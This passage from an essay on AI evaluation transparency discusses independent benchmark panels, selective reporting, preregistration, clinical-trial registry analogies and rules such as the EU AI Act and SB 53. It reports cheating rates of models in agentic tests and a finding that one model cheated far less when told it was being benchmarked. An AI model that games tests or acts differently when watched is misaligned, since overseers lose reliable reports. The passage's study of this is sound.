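A panel also makes selective quotation easy to detect. Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to Eastmoney, attackers succeeded least often against two of Google's newer models, at 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Google could advertise those figures and leave out Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate, but anyone could look up that rate.

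The panel is complete only within each benchmark. Gray Swan has reports on 78 models, but only 54 have results for chemical and biological misuse, and only 20 have results for cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results, and Gemini 4 Neon's has eight. A reader who compared models by their average scores would be comparing results from different sets of tests. These gaps are less worrying than those in a system card, because the developers did not choose which results to leave out.

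Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A developer that buys a private evaluation may be able to decide whether to cite it, so those results can still be reported selectively.

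A panel of released models cannot show what a developer found in its own tests or how many tests it ran. The developer may have tested earlier versions, a version without safeguards, or hazards that the panel doesn't cover. The panel can cast doubt on a developer's claim, for example if the developer reports almost no cheating and its model cheats in half of the panel's runs. But the results could differ because the tests used different scenarios, even if the developer withheld nothing.

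Even independent tests of the same behaviour can disagree widely. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios, but about 10% and 30% of the time, respectively, on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The post also reports that Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one scenario fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%). peralice calls the findings very tentative, but if they hold up, even a complete panel could understate cheating in ordinary use.

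### Registering plans in advance

In many sciences, researchers can preregister a study by publishing their hypothesis and planned experiments before they start. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, propose that AI researchers adopt the practice and publish more negative results. They note that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration, although NeurIPS held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Researchers in other fields who have tried it report more stress and longer projects, but generally recommend it.

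An AI developer's registered plan would list the model version, evaluations, settings, number of attempts and pass thresholds before anyone knew the scores. Developers often add tests while a model is in training, so the plan would need dated amendments. It would still serve its purpose if the amendments stayed public and the developer had to account for every test in the original plan.

Existing reporting schemes only partly cover such plans. The framework behind *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, includes preregistration, but the cards record only what is likely to appear in published documents and leave commitments made before testing to separate registries. STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, covers whether a report states what would falsify its conclusions and whether the developer registered this in advance. But its 28 criteria apply to the evaluations in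 the report, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still leave out its worst evaluation.

In medicine, a register of trials has revealed how selectively journals report results. Drug companies that want approval in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials, including those they never publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as negative, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published.

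A reader of the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive (94%). If the reader also knew that there were 74 trials in all, they could have calculated bounds of 48/74 and 71/74, or 65% and 96%. The true share of positive trials was 38/74, or 51%, which is below the lower bound because worst-case bounds allow for missing results but not for published results that are wrong. An AI developer would create the same problem by changing the scoring rule or the pass bar after seeing a poor result. A registered plan would make that change visible.

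Registration may also change what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after researchers began to register their trials and main outcomes, only two did. Other changes may explain part of the drop, including improvements in ordinary care that left less room for a new treatment to help.

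But a duty to report doesn't guarantee compliance. US law requires many trials to post their results on a public register within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41% had done so on time and only 64% had reported at all. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an economics journal that required authors to deposit their data. When researchers checked the archive in 2006, it held only 68 of 266 required entries.

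A partly ignored register is still better than none because it gives the total, which lets readers calculate bounds and see whose results are overdue. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that departures from the original plan often go unreported, and a public plan lets readers find them.

### What laws and agreements require

Current rules on AI mostly require developers to give regulators detailed information and the public a summary.

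The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. Companies with the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out material that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

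California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and applies to developers of the most advanced models. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature states that it intends "to create more transparency". Large developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, but the report need only summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.

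The law requires even less public disclosure about models that a company uses internally. An earlier draft included a provision on publishing assessments of internal use (Stanford Law School, 2025), but later amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements (California State Assembly analysis). Large developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services (bill text reproduced by Sidley). These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't request copies (CalMatters bill summary). The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

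The newest US-wide commitments are voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House is considering making them binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

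| Rule or agreement | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulators, on request | Technical documentation with evaluation results |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | A report on each of the most powerful models |
| EU code of practice | The public, where necessary | A summary of that report |
| SB 53, new releases | The public | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
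| SB 53, internal use | The state, in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | Depends on the terms of the audit |

None of these rules gives the public every result, but a summary with the right numbers could still be enough to calculate a pass rate. For example, "we ran 50 evaluations and the model passed 20" gives a pass rate of 40% without revealing any individual test. Regulators could therefore improve the public record considerably by requiring counts of evaluations started, finished, passed and published.

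The audits under the accord could supply the same numbers, but only if the auditors examine evaluation results and are allowed to publish what they find. If an audit checks only whether a company followed its own procedures, the company could pass while withholding every unfavourable score, provided those procedures allow it.

### Reasons for withholding results

Security, commercial secrecy and the need to keep test questions out of training data are legitimate reasons to withhold information, but they mostly apply to a test's content rather than its existence or score. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its questions private and publishes the results. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers with private benchmarks publish one example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Under STREAM, an item that a company withholds as sensitive still counts as reported if a third party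 attests to it. SB 53 lets developers redact public documents for reasons such as security and trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

If even a test's title would reveal too much, a developer could deposit the full list with an auditor before testing and publish only the number of tests in each category. It could also publish a hash of the list, a short code calculated from the file. Outsiders can't work out the list from a properly made hash, but any later change to the list would produce a different code. The auditor could then confirm that the developer had not removed a test after seeing its score. The hash would not show that the original list was complete.

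Publishing a score is sometimes dangerous, because attackers can use it to choose a model. The developer could report the score to a regulator and delay publication until the safeguards have improved. Or it could publish a broad range, such as "above the level of human experts", which still reveals that the result was unfavourable.

A narrow exemption for security would only slightly reduce how accurately readers can know the pass rate. The second developer in the earlier comparison withheld five of its 50 results, and its pass rate was still known to within ten points. But the exemption could hide much more about the worst failure. If the five withheld results are from tests of whether the model can help with a weapon, they matter most, and an auditor would have to read all five.
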